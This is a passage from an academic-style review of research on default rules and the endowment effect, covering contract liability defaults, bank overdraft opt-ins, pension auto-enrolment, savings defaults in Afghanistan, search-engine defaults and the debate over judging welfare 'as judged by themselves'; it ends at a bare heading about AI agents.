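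### Does the gap come from the experiment?

A more basic challenge is that WTA and WTP may differ because people misunderstand what the experimenter is asking. Someone asked to name a selling price may start high, as in haggling, even if the rules of the experiment make that a mistake. Earlier experimenters had tried to prevent such errors by keeping answers anonymous, letting people practise, or using a pricing method that rewards honesty. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler combined all of these precautions and trained their subjects extensively in the pricing method. They found no gap between WTA and WTP for mugs.

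In *Against Endowment Theory*, Klass and Zeiler (2013) brought into law the argument that the gaps earlier studies found between buying and selling prices were poor evidence of loss aversion. Legal scholars had used the endowment effect since the early 1990s to predict how holding an entitlement would change the value people say it has. Klass and Zeiler concluded that the evidence no longer justified this.

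Plott and Zeiler ran their procedure with lotteries as well as mugs, and the lottery data, which they left out of their 2005 article, show a significant and persistent gap. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden collected new data in a reassessment of the experiment and found the same pattern, with no gap for mugs but one for lotteries. This matters for contracts because the value of a clause about late parcels, like that of a lottery ticket, depends on something that may never happen.

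The result for mugs has not replicated in every study either. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used the training and practice rounds and still found a gap for mugs. They found it even among people who had apparently understood the task, meaning those who never chose a clearly worse option in the paid practice rounds.

Plott and Zeiler wrote in a 2011 reply to their critics that experimenters can turn the gap for ordinary goods "on and off" by changing the procedure. The evidence supports this claim better than the broader one that the gap is always a mistake. But the claim does not explain what the change in procedure removes. Knetsch and Wong objected in 2009 that Plott and Zeiler had shown people the mug without really handing it over, so owners may not have felt that it was theirs. If so, the experiment removed the sense of ownership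 along with the misunderstanding. This raises doubt about whether default terms produce the gap, because a liability rule cannot be handed over.

Even where the gap appears, it may not be a simple mark-up on a stable value. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, asked a representative sample of 3,000 American adults for their buying and selling prices for a lottery, with real money at stake. If the regret formula held for each person, those with high selling prices would tend to have high buying prices. The two prices were at best slightly correlated. The formula can still describe the averages in Korobkin's groups, but it is probably a poor guide to what any one lawyer will do.

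### Paying people to price a liability rule

Marcin and Nicklisch (2014), in *Testing the Endowment Effect for Default Rules*, returned to the *Hadley* rule with these concerns in mind. They recruited 107 students at the University of Hamburg to play either a company waiting for a delivery or the firm delivering it. Everyone knew the delivery had a 50 percent chance of being late. The default made one of the two players bear the whole loss from a delay.

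In one of the seven contracts, the default protected one player, who received 10 units of experimental money whether the delivery was on time or late. The other player received 10 units if it was on time and 5 if it was late. Protection was worth 2.50 units on average, and more to anyone who disliked risk. Both players had another 5 units to trade with. The protected player named the least she would accept to swap positions, and the other named the most he would pay. Each student saw each contract twice, once with protection and once without, so Marcin and Nicklisch could compare two prices from the same person.

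For 90 of the students, another player's answer decided whether a trade took place. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they swapped positions at the seller's price. This gives sellers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose protection is worth exactly 3 units to a seller, and the buyer's price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5. If she asks for a units, she makes a deal with probability (5 − a) ÷ 5 and gains a − 3 from it, so her expected gain is

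(a − 3)(5 − a) ÷ 5.

A seller who values the protection at 3 gains nothing by asking for 3. Asking for 3.50 gains her 0.15 on average, and asking for 4 gains her 0.20, the most she can get. A buyer has no such reason to understate his value, because his offer affects whether he trades but not what he pays. A person who values the protection at 3 in either role would therefore ask for 4 as a seller and offer 3 as a buyer, a ratio of 1.33. The students' median ratio was 1.31. Strategy alone could produce a gap of that size, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about attachment to the default.

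The other 17 students used a method devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, in which a computer draws the price at random. A seller states her minimum before the draw. If the drawn price is at least that high, she sells at the drawn price, and otherwise she keeps her protection. Suppose again that protection is worth 3 units to her. If she asks for 4 and the computer draws 3.50, she misses a gain of 0.50. If she asks for 2 and it draws 2.50, she sells at a loss of 0.50. Asking for 3 avoids both mistakes. For the same reason, a buyer should state exactly what protection is worth to him.

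The gap remained. The median ratio was 1.45, and the difference between WTA and WTP was statistically significant for six of the seven contracts. These were the average prices for the four contracts with the larger stakes:

| Protected player gets | Other player gets | WTA and WTP, paired players | WTA and WTP, random price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 or 5 | 3.67 and 2.72 | 3.75 and 2.42 |
| 15 | 15 or 10 | 3.68 and 2.82 | 3.45 and 2.77 |
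| 10 | 12 or 8 | 2.48 and 1.77 | 2.35 and 1.70 |
| 5 | 7 or 3 | 2.61 and 1.71 | 2.48 and 1.60 |

The third contract casts doubt on how well the students understood the task. A player who gives up a certain 10 for a chance of 12 or 8 can lose at most 2 units, so nobody should want more than 2 to make the swap. Yet with the random price, the average seller asked for 2.35. Across the three contracts where this error was possible, 24 to 59 percent of selling prices were too high to make sense, depending on the contract and the pricing method. Errors were less common among buyers, at up to 35 percent.

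When Marcin and Nicklisch removed these answers, the average prices for the third contract under the random-price method fell to 0.77 and 0.62, and one of the three gaps under that method was no longer significant. The same check is impossible for the first two contracts in the table, which are closest to the *Hadley* rule, because nobody could name a price above 5, the most a player could lose in them. Misunderstanding probably accounts for part of the gap, but with only 17 people, it is hard to say how much.

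The students did not close the gap with practice over the 14 paid rounds. Marcin and Nicklisch found that the ratio of WTA to WTP was smaller when protection was worth more on average, and they took this as a sign that people think harder when a choice clearly matters. Much of the difference may be arithmetic, because about the same gap in money makes a smaller ratio when both prices are higher. Among the paired players, the gap was 0.95 and 0.86 units in the first two contracts, where protection added 2.50 to the average payoff, and 0.71 and 0.90 units in the other two, where it added nothing. The gap in money, rather than the ratio, determines how far apart two parties' values must be before they will replace a default.

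Neither version of the experiment let the players talk. Sloof and colleagues did let pairs bargain over which remedy for breach would apply to their contract, and the default remedy prevailed more often than the alternative. But it prevailed because the rules imposed it whenever a pair failed to agree. Marcin and Nicklisch point out that the players' proposals did not favour it. A default can therefore shape the final contract when negotiations fail, even if making a term the default does not make either side want it more.

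Marcin and Nicklisch found ratios of 1.3 and 1.45, a little below the 1.6 Korobkin found for late parcels and well below his 3.4 for the impossibility excuse. The students they tested knew the odds exactly, but real parties to a contract rarely do, so these ratios may understate the gap in practice.

### How banks moved customers off a default

In all of these experiments, the other party waits for an answer. Under the 2010 rule, which applied to cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases, banks did not simply wait for customers to sign up for overdraft cover. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) explains that the Federal Reserve chose a default because most people stay in a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically, and it expected bank customers to keep the default too.

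The fees were large relative to the amounts overdrawn. A typical debit card overdraft was $20, and a typical fee was $27. If the customer repaid the money after a week, the fee amounted to interest of more than 7,000 percent a year. Most customers never paid such fees. About 14 percent of account holders overdrew five or more times a year, and they paid over 90 percent of all the fees. The regulators particularly wanted to protect this group.

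By the end of 2010, 15 percent of all accounts at a set of large banks had overdraft cover, according to a government study that Willis cites. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, the figure was 45 percent, and at the banks most successful at signing them up it was 66 percent. Some large banks were soon signing up more than half of their new customers. Most people kept the default of no cover, having little use for overdrafts anyway, but the frequent overdrafters it was meant for were much more likely to give it up.

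Willis shows how banks took away or reversed most of the forces that usually keep people in a default:

- New customers had to tick one of two boxes, so declining cover took as much effort as accepting it. Some banks also blocked online banking until the customer had answered.
- Banks kept asking customers who had declined. In one survey, almost half of those who signed up said they had done so partly to stop the marketing.
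- Banks could ask for consent before the rule took effect, while customers still had the cover. Their advertisements warned people not to "lose" it, and one employee reported that nearly everyone agreed on hearing that their account would stay the same.
- Customers misunderstood the choice. Sixty percent of those who signed up did so partly to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, though no such fee existed.

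The warnings about losing cover fit Korobkin's inertia theory well. Customers seem to have treated their existing account, rather than the legal default, as the starting point, and their attachment to it favoured the bank.

People who frequently overdraw may have signed up because they wanted the cover, but Willis cites surveys that suggest otherwise. More than three quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a purchase declined than pay a $35 fee, and more than half of those who had paid a fee on a card purchase or cash withdrawal did not believe they had ever signed up. Mentioning a $35 fee in the question encourages people to reject the cover, and someone short of cash at a petrol station may feel differently. But people who don't know they signed up have not shown that they wanted the cover.

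Willis concludes that a default meant to protect consumers is likely to fail when a firm has a strong motive to oppose it, the firm can reach consumers while they are choosing, the choice is confusing, and consumers are unsure what they want. Pension enrolment meets the last three conditions but not the first, since employers and plan providers usually gain when more people join. Confusion and uncertainty help a default stick when nobody opposes it, but they also make it easier for an opposing firm to get consumers to opt out.

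The example of credit cards supports her first condition. American law also barred card companies by default from charging customers for exceeding their credit limit, but it capped the size and number of fees they could charge anyone who agreed to them. The companies then had little to gain from persuading customers to agree, and many dropped the fee. Willis's evidence on strong preferences comes from an experiment with low-income taxpayers. Putting part of their tax refund into savings by default did not make them save more, probably because they had already planned how to spend the money.

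### Leaving a default without knowing whether it suits

People can also abandon a default in large numbers without any firm pushing them to. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) shows that the cost of becoming informed can lead consumers to opt out of a default that suits most of them, just as it can lead them to stay with a poor one.

Their example has two options, such as a basic warranty and a broader one at a higher price. Out of 100 people, 60 would be $10 worse off with the broader warranty after paying the extra price, and the other 40 would be $20 better off. Switching away from the default costs $1. At first, people know these odds but not which group they belong to, so the broader warranty looks worth an average of $2 more than the basic one (0.4 × $20 − 0.6 × $10).

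Suppose it costs too much to find out more. If the basic warranty is the default, all 100 people leave it, because they expect to gain $2 for a cost of $1. That is sensible given what they know, even though the basic warranty is best for 60 of them. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this uninformed opt-out. If the broader warranty is the default, all 100 stay.

Now suppose people can pay to learn which group they are in. With the basic warranty as the default, an informed person has a 40 percent chance of gaining $19 by switching, which is worth $7.60. An uninformed person switches and expects $1, so the information is worth $6.60. With the broader warranty as the default, an informed person expects 0.4 × $20 − 0.6 × $1 = $7.40. An uninformed person stays and expects $2, so the information is worth only $5.40.

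| Cost of finding out | Basic warranty is the default | Broader warranty is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Below $5.40 | Everyone finds out and 40 leave | Everyone finds out and 60 leave |
| Between $5.40 and $6.60 | Everyone finds out and 40 leave | Nobody finds out and nobody leaves |
| Above $6.60 | Nobody finds out and all 100 leave | Nobody finds out and nobody leaves |

The basic warranty is the better default when information is cheap, because fewer people pay to leave it, while the broader warranty is better when information is expensive, because nobody pays to leave it. In the middle range, the basic warranty gives people a reason to find out what suits them, which is worthwhile only if finding out costs less than $5.60. Above that, each person does better to accept the broader warranty, with its average gain of $2, without finding out.

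Mistaken beliefs can reverse the pattern. If buyers think that 80 percent of them belong to the group that loses from the broader warranty, they will value it at −$4 on average. They will keep the basic warranty if it is the default and pay $1 to opt out of the broader one if that is the default. Lawmakers who know the true odds cannot help these buyers by making the broader warranty the default, because the buyers will pay the $1 to opt out.

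The example weakens Sunstein's test, which compares how many people leave each of two opposite defaults. When information is expensive in this example, nobody leaves the broader warranty and everybody leaves the basic one, although the basic one suits 60 percent of them. The test picks the option with the higher average value, but lawmakers cannot rely on it to identify what most people would want if they knew more.

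The model holds fixed how much each person values either warranty, yet it can produce a default that everyone keeps or one that everyone leaves. Opt-out rates alone are therefore weak evidence for or against Korobkin's claim that defaults change preferences. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar believe that most people who signed up for overdraft cover did so uninformed, which fits the surveys in Willis's article. The model explains less about why so many misunderstood the choice, and the banks' marketing surely contributed to that.

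### Companies with lawyers

Sophisticated parties should find it easier to opt out of a default that does not suit them. Bernard Black argued in 1990 that this makes most of corporate law trivial, since even small corporations consult lawyers who know the alternatives. Willis similarly predicts that bank staff probably have overdraft cover on their own accounts only if they want it.

Some American states had takeover statutes that covered companies unless they opted out, while others required companies to opt in. Yair Listokin compared the two groups in 2009 and found that companies were much more likely to be covered when coverage was the default, even though they were large enough to have good legal advice. Drafting costs are a poor explanation for the difference, because a company's lawyers could copy the necessary clause from the statute or from another company.

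This is good evidence that defaults matter to sophisticated parties, but it does not show that anyone became attached to the statute. Changing a corporate charter usually takes a proposal from the directors and a vote of the shareholders. Laws against hostile takeovers protect directors and managers, who have little reason to propose giving up that protection. Shareholders may refuse to add such protection where it is missing. Each side can block a change it dislikes, much as each player could in the bargaining experiment by Sloof and colleagues. The default then stays in place without any change in preferences.

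Control over the procedure can also work against a default. Shareholders have a default right to damages from directors who breach their duty of care. Willis observes that directors draft the amendments that would remove this right, decide when shareholders vote on them, and so can influence how shareholders see the choice. In corporate law, as in banking, whether a default sticks seems to depend a great deal on whether the party that controls the process likes it.

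### Pooled estimates and long-run savings

Default effects vary too widely between studies for any one study to settle how large they are. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 data sets on choices such as savings, insurance and organ donation, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. That is roughly the difference between 35 percent of people choosing an option when it is not the default and 65 percent choosing it when it is. Effects tended to be larger when people could take the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

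Averages like this one can be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations in the original analysis, but only 0.04, close to zero, after Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias.

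The corrected figure does not apply directly to defaults because it averages them with reminders, labels and other nudges that usually do much less. Maier and colleagues also found signs that effects still differed a good deal between studies. The large default effects in pension enrolment and car insurance come from the records of real employees and drivers, and publication bias cannot have created them. But the correction is a good reason not to rely on 0.68 to predict the effect in a new setting. The experiments on contract terms are too few and too varied for a similar correction, and several are small studies, where publication bias tends to be worst.

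Retirement saving provides the best evidence on how long a default effect lasts. In early work on American pension plans with automatic enrolment, James Choi and colleagues found that between 65 and 87 percent of new participants saved at the default rate. In later Vanguard figures cited by Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, however, 57 percent of automatically enrolled employees were saving at more than the default rate thirty months after joining. Employees who had to sign up themselves partly caught up, with participation rising from 32 to 59 percent over their first three years.

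In 2019, 91 percent of employees took part in plans with automatic enrolment, compared with 60 percent in plans without it. The average contribution, however, was slightly lower with automatic enrolment, at 6.7 percent of pay against 7.1 percent. If these averages cover only people who contribute, plans with automatic enrolment collected about 6.1 percent of pay per eligible employee, and the others about 4.3 percent. The gap in saving is therefore proportionally smaller than the gap in participation. Employers that chose automatic enrolment may also have differed from the others in other ways.

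In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine American pension plans. Many employees leave their jobs within a few years, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they go. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. They estimated that raising the contribution rate automatically each year adds another 0.3 percent, partly because only 40 percent of employees accept the first increase. For someone earning $60,000, the two effects total $540 a year.

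The effect of a default liability clause need not shrink as the effect of a savings default does. An employee sees the pension contribution on every payslip and must decide what to do with the account when leaving the job. The shop and the carrier usually sign once, and may not look at the clause again until a parcel is late.

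## Telling a changed preference from a default left in place

Pension records show what employees ended up with, but not why. Someone who stays in a plan may have come to want it, or may never have got round to leaving. Korobkin's claim is about what people want, so evidence for it has to distinguish between these two possibilities, which is usually impossible from figures on choices alone.

A small model shows the difficulty. Suppose that preferences are fixed and that a share a of people prefer option A to option B. People who like the default keep it. Of those who don't, a share s keep it anyway, because they forget, put it off or dislike the paperwork, and the rest switch. If A is the default, the people who end up with it are those who prefer it plus those who would rather have B but stay put:

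a + s(1 − a).

If B is the default, only people who prefer A and act on that preference end up with A:

a(1 − s).

The first share minus the second is s. Dividing the second share by 1 − s then gives a.

When the default was that each side pays its own legal fees, 10 of the 17 students Korobkin asked preferred that rule. When the default was that the loser pays, 5 of 18 did. The model gives s = 0.588 − 0.278 = 0.310 and a = 0.278 ÷ 0.690 = 0.403. For the car insurance defaults in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, the same calculation gives s = 0.55 and a = 0.44. On this account, about 40 percent of the students preferred that each side pay its own fees whatever the default was, and about three in ten of those who disliked the default left it in place. On the rival account, all the students chose the rule they wanted, and the default changed which rule that was.

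Both accounts reproduce Korobkin's two figures exactly. This is not evidence for the model, because it has two unknowns and only two figures to match. It will fit almost any result in which an option is more popular as the default.

### The group with no default

Korobkin's third group tests the model because its 17 students had no default to keep. If the model were right, the share choosing to pay their own fees would have been a, or 40 percent, but it was 65 percent.

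This doesn't show that the defaults had changed what the other students wanted. If each default did convert a share s of the people who would otherwise prefer the other rule, the algebra would be the same as before, and the group with no default should again divide 40 to 60. More generally, as long as a default only attracts people to itself, the share in a group without one should lie between 28 and 59 percent, whether the default changes what people want or only what they do. The observed 65 percent is outside that range, though by only one student.

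One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the third group treated the usual American rule of paying one's own lawyers as the default, as Korobkin suspected. The model would then predict 59 percent for this group, which is close to what happened. Another is that the students who preferred the American rule were more willing than the others to accept a default they disliked. If they were the only students who did so, the true value of *a* would be 59 percent, and about half of them would have accepted the loser-pays rule when it was the law.

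The remaining explanation for the gap between 40 and 65 percent is chance. With groups of 17 and 18 students, the data are compatible with any value of s from about zero to 0.62, and any value of a from about 0.18 to 0.63. Even if the model were exactly right, chance would produce a gap this large about 13 percent of the time. Korobkin would have needed around 60 students in each group to be likely to detect a gap of that size.

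The fixed-preference account also doesn't fit this survey well. The students had no paperwork to put off, so on that account they could have stuck with the default only because they didn't think hard about the question or didn't want to advise a change.

### People who choose the same under either default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a more general method, which does not require the people who stay put to resemble everybody else. It starts from the people whom the default does not move. They call someone consistent who would choose the same option under both defaults, and they make four assumptions:

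- What a person prefers does not depend on which option is the default.
- Which default a person meets is unrelated to how that person would choose, as when a researcher assigns defaults at random.
- Consistent people prefer what they choose.
- A default never drives anyone away from itself.

Researchers usually see each person under only one default, so they cannot tell directly who is consistent. But under the fourth assumption, someone who rejects an option even when it is the default would also reject it when it is not, so anyone who chooses against the default must be consistent.

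Goldin and Reck give the example of an invented internet company that wants to use its customers' data. When customers must opt in, 40 percent allow it, but when they must opt out, 65 percent allow it and 35 percent refuse. The 40 percent and the 35 percent chose against the default, so 75 percent of customers would make the same choice under either default, and 40 ÷ 75, or 53 percent, of these prefer to share their data. The other 25 percent accept whichever default the company sets.

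For Korobkin's students, this calculation gives 40 percent, the same as the small model, but for Goldin and Reck that figure describes only the 69 percent of students whom the default did not move. Extending it to the whole class requires assuming that the other 31 percent had the same tastes. Without that assumption, the method gives only a range for the class, from 28 to 59 percent.

They applied the method to records from a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in April 1998. Participation was 49 percent before the change and 86 percent after it. About 63 percent of employees were therefore consistent, and 78 percent of those preferred to be in the plan. How many of all employees preferred it depends on what one is willing to assume about the rest:

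| Assumption added to the basic ones | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None, and some people may choose against a default because it is the default | At least 35% |
| None | 49% to 86% |
| Consistent employees are at least as keen on the plan as the rest | 49% to 78% |
| Employees of the same pay, age, sex and race are equally keen, consistent or not | 75% |
| Within such groups, people follow the default when little is at stake for them | 69% |
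| Consistent employees are exactly as keen as the rest | 78% |

In groups where more employees chose consistently, more also preferred the plan. This counts against the last row and suggests that employees whose choices followed the default were less keen on the plan. A clear majority still favours enrolling in all the single-figure estimates.

Researchers can learn more about the people who follow the default by changing how easily it sways them. Goldin and Reck suggest using time pressure, a distracting memory task or a simpler form, none of which should alter what anyone prefers. Suppose the internet company makes its privacy choice easier to understand, and 45 percent of customers now share their data when they must opt in and 50 percent when they must opt out. The proportion who would make the same choice under either default has risen from 75 to 95 percent, but the proportion who would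 share under either default has risen only from 40 to 45 percent. So only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share, which could not be learned from the first set of figures. A researcher could do the same with legal fees by giving half the students a fuller explanation of the two rules.

None of this can settle the dispute over Korobkin's claim, because the first assumption is that the default does not change what people want. If it does, the method does not apply, and everyone may simply prefer what they chose. Goldin and Reck think the assumption is safe for pensions, since it is hard to imagine that the way an employer arranges enrolment changes how much people want to save. They add that existing employees at the firm did not move towards the new default contribution rate, which they might have done if they had taken it as advice. To test the assumption, researchers have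 to look at more than a single choice between two options.

### A default that few people keep

If a default works only because people leave it in place, it cannot lead them to choose a different option. *The default pull* (Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues, 2012) reports a default that seemed to do so. In the study, 82 students at the University of Pennsylvania divided 10 points, worth 25 cents each, between themselves and an anonymous partner four times. A random half of the students then had their choices carried out.

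In each of the four rounds, the computer listed 13 possible divisions in a new order. In three rounds, the division at the top was already selected. It was keeping everything in one round, splitting evenly in another and giving everything away in another. In the remaining round, nothing was selected. The order of the rounds varied between students.

The version a student met first made the most difference:

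| Selected in the first round | Average given away over four rounds, out of $10 |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | $1.47 |
| Nothing | $2.09 |
| Split evenly | $2.71 |
| Give everything | $3.14 |

Few students gave everything away, even when that was the default. Students with that default mostly switched to an even split, and they chose it about as often as students whose default was an even split. The small model can't explain this result, because in it a default can only keep people at an option they would otherwise leave.

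Dhingra and colleagues explain the effect by supposing that people are unsure what they want. A student given the same choice many times might keep all the money seven times out of ten and split it evenly the other three. If "give everything" is already selected on the screen, she considers whether she wants to do that. She doesn't, but considering it reminds her of reasons to be generous, and she would now split the money evenly five times out of ten. This explanation resembles query theory, except that the thoughts a default prompts can make people more likely to choose a different option.

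Inattention is a poor explanation, because students had to search a reshuffled list every round to find the division they wanted. They also stayed close to their first choice after the default changed, which could be due to habit or a wish to appear consistent over four nearly identical decisions in a few minutes.

It is harder to rule out that students took the default as a hint from the experimenters. Dhingra and colleagues argue that the preselected option looked accidental, that 20 of the 69 students who answered had not noticed it, and that only 3 of 37 thought it had affected them. But of the 26 students who had noticed it and were in the group asked for a reason, 18 suspected an attempt to influence them. Students' denials that the default affected them are weak evidence, since Dhingra and colleagues themselves say people are unaware of the effect. A student who suspects that the experimenters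 hope for generosity may give more without valuing generosity any more than before. The study shows that a default can do more than keep people at the preselected option, but not that it changed what they valued.

### Savings in Afghanistan after the default had ended

If a default keeps people from switching but doesn't change what they want, its effect should disappear once everyone has to choose. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested this with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Each got a savings account on the company's mobile payment system. A random half started with 5 percent of their salary going into the account and the others started at zero, but anyone could change their rate with a call or a text message. Roshan also matched employees' savings at a randomly assigned rate of 0, 25 or 50 percent.

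After two months, employees with the 5 percent default were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving, about the same effect as a 50 percent top-up. When the six-month trial ended, Roshan stopped the top-ups and required every employee to decide whether to keep saving.

Employees who had never had a top-up are the most informative, because their incentives did not change:

| Employees with no top-up | Saving after two months | Chose to save when the trial ended |
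|---|---|---|
| Default of zero | 1% | 34% |
| Default of 5 percent of salary | 48% | 50% |

The first row shows that a default can hide a preference for saving. Only one of the 161 employees in this group had opted in during the first two pay periods, yet a third said yes when they had to answer. Applied to the two-month figures, the small model gives an estimate of about 2 percent for the share who preferred to save. This is far too low because the model assumes that people who wanted to save were no more likely to put off acting than people who didn't. Goldin and Reck's range, from 1 to 48 percent, includes the third who later said yes. However, the two decisions were not quite the same. By the time they had to answer, employees had had six months to get to know the account, and they answered in a face-to-face survey, where some may have found it easier to say yes.

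Blumenstock and colleagues tried to find out why employees had not acted earlier. Most of the effect during the trial seems to have come from people putting off the trouble of working out how much to save. Employees who gave extra weight to the present in tests of patience were more likely to stay at the default. Inattention was not the main reason, since only 6 of the 224 employees who received a text reminder then changed their rate. After a session with a financial adviser, 54 of 469 changed theirs. The default is also unlikely to have seemed like advice, because employees knew that a lottery had assigned it, and hardly anyone who moved from zero chose 5 percent.

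Procrastination cannot explain the 16-point gap that remained when everyone had to choose, so the default must have changed something about the employees themselves by then. Their survey answers suggest that much of this change was learning. About 71 percent of those with the 5 percent default said they were not too short of money to save, compared with 64 percent of the others. The 5 percent group was also more likely to try to save every month and to say that the account had changed their desire to save. But about 95 percent of both groups agreed that saving was important. That share had little room to rise, but it fits the idea that employees already valued saving and discovered that they could afford it.

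The results for the top-ups support the same conclusion. Among employees whose default was zero, 48 percent of those who had received a 50 percent top-up chose to go on saving, compared with 34 percent of those who had received none. The top-up had led people to save without changing their default, so the experience of saving probably mattered more than the default itself.

Habit may explain the later choices, because people who have lived on 95 percent of their pay for six months may find it easy to continue. Blumenstock and colleagues caution that the choices need not show habit, since employees may just have learned how much they could comfortably save. Requiring a choice also doesn't remove every influence of the status quo. Saying yes took the same effort for everyone, but it meant continuing for some employees and starting for others, and Korobkin's inertia theory predicts that people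 prefer to continue.

### Users paid to try another search engine

Experience with the default may also explain why people prefer it when they have to choose. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied American computer users, nearly all of whom searched with Google. Most used the Chrome browser, where Google is the default. The researchers recorded participants' searches through a browser extension for two months and randomly assigned the participants to different treatments.

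One group of Google users had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it. Only 1.2 percent switched to Microsoft's Bing. If preferences are fixed, this appears to prove that very few of these users had stayed with Google only because it was the default.

Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they too had to choose. Of the 58 percent who switched for the money, 33 percent kept Bing after the payments ended. The people who took the money may have liked Google less to begin with, so the safer comparison includes those who refused it. In the last week of the study, Bing's share of searches was 22 percent among everyone offered the two weeks' payment and 2.5 percent among those who had only had to choose. Both groups had faced the same choice with the same help, and the difference between them was two weeks' experience with Bing.

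The researchers paid a further group $10 to switch to Bing for two days and then did not raise the subject. After two months, those who had switched were still doing 46 percent of their searches on Bing, compared with 35 percent among people who had used it for two weeks and then had to choose. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of inattention, and probably too low, because a two-day offer also attracts people who are more attached to Google. When Allcott and colleagues later asked some of the users who had stayed with Bing after the two-day offer for their reasons, 38 percent said they wanted to keep it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

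Users who had actively chosen to stay gave different reasons, and could choose more than one. Sixty-six percent said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. The first answer suggests learning and the second suggests habit, or perhaps skill in using an unfamiliar page. Allcott and colleagues treat both as an increase in how much the user values Bing, because their predictions for the market are almost the same either way. The distinction matters more when asking whether a default changes preferences. Someone who learns that Bing is good has corrected a mistaken belief, while someone who has got used to Bing gets more out of it than a newcomer who knows the same facts.

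In one treatment, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some users, which made the results less useful. These users' opinion of Bing improved much less, as one would expect if they were learning about its quality. But their use of Bing did not clearly fall. The estimated drop was 3.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from zero to about 9. If users had stayed mainly because of what they learned about the results, one would expect a larger drop, so habit may have played a considerable part.

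Allcott and colleagues estimate that trying Bing lowered the payment the median Chrome user would want to use it for two weeks from $3.20 to $2.99. That 21-cent drop was enough to change many choices because many users were close to indifferent. Similarly, when two contract clauses are worth nearly the same to the parties, a default that only slightly changes the value of one may affect which they choose.

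But contracts offer less chance to learn. A user can tell within two weeks whether a search engine is any good, while the shop and the carrier would need years of late parcels to discover whether full liability suited them. A company that has always worked under the *Hadley* rule may prefer it for the same reason that most Google users prefer Google, and requiring the company to choose would not reveal that reason.

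### Whose judgement counts

Even if researchers could establish that a default had changed what people want, lawmakers would still have to decide whether to count the new preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in *Nudge* that policies of this sort should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, considers how that test applies when the policy influences people's judgement.

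In his example, Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it and doesn't want to switch. If her employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with broad cover, she would have preferred that one. Her approval is endogenous, meaning that the default produces it. Asking her before enrolment does not help, because she has no view yet, and asking her afterwards favours whichever plan she has.

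Other cases are easier because the person's judgement is the same before and after the default. Sunstein describes a professor who has long thought she should join her university's pension plan but has never got round to it, and who is glad when the university enrols her. Many of the Afghan employees whose default contribution was zero were probably in her position, since they chose to save as soon as they had to decide.

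Sunstein concedes that the test does not give a single answer for people like Mary. It still rules out some defaults, because if she had disliked the cheap plan after living with it, the plan would have failed the test. But he admits that it is not entirely comforting to approve of a policy because it changed people's minds, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

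Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions. People might be happy whichever option they chose, so their own judgement cannot settle which was better. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes the underlying worry that people may approve of having been steered towards a life-changing experience only because it changed their values. Mary's case, which concerns only a rule about late parcels, shows that the problem arises even when a decision is not life-changing, whenever people had no settled view before the default gave them one.

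One response to Mary's two judgements is to ask what she would prefer if she were fully informed and free of bias. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that such a preference exists. As Sunstein summarises his view, this approach assumes that each of us has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, surrounded by a shell of psychological errors, and psychology gives no good reason to believe in such an agent. People can also respond to how an option is presented without making a mistake. A diner who likes both salad and burgers may take whichever is nearest, and she has made no error whose correction would reveal a hidden preference.

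Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of its own test. In the first, a policy helps people who know they lack self-control and want help. In the second, it serves the preferences people would supposedly have if they made no errors. Sugden accepts that the first reading works but thinks it covers few cases, because people rarely admit to lacking self-control. Sunstein replied with an online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent of whom agreed that they had some problem with self-control. The question began by telling them that many people believe they have such a problem, which makes it easy to agree.

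Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, raises a similar objection to the second reading. Thaler and Sunstein measure people's mistakes against their "purified" preferences, but the research they rely on finds that people have no stable ranking of the options. Sunstein answers that people often do have clear aims that ignorance or bias keeps them from achieving, which is true of the professor but does not help with Mary.

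Goldin and Reck's method can accommodate Sugden's doubt. They note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no preference worth counting can count only the preferences of consistent people. In Korobkin's class, lawmakers could then count the views of 69 percent of the students on legal fees. The other 31 percent would have no true preference between the rules, and surveying more students would not reveal one.

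Sunstein suggests two ways to choose a default for such people. Lawmakers can ask directly which outcome makes people's lives go better, or they can look at what informed people select when they have to choose. The second is less intrusive, but the search-engine experiment shows that its result depends heavily on who counts as informed. Most Google users would have said they knew enough to choose, and almost all of them chose Google, but fewer did so after using Bing for two weeks.

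## How AI agents fill gaps in instructions

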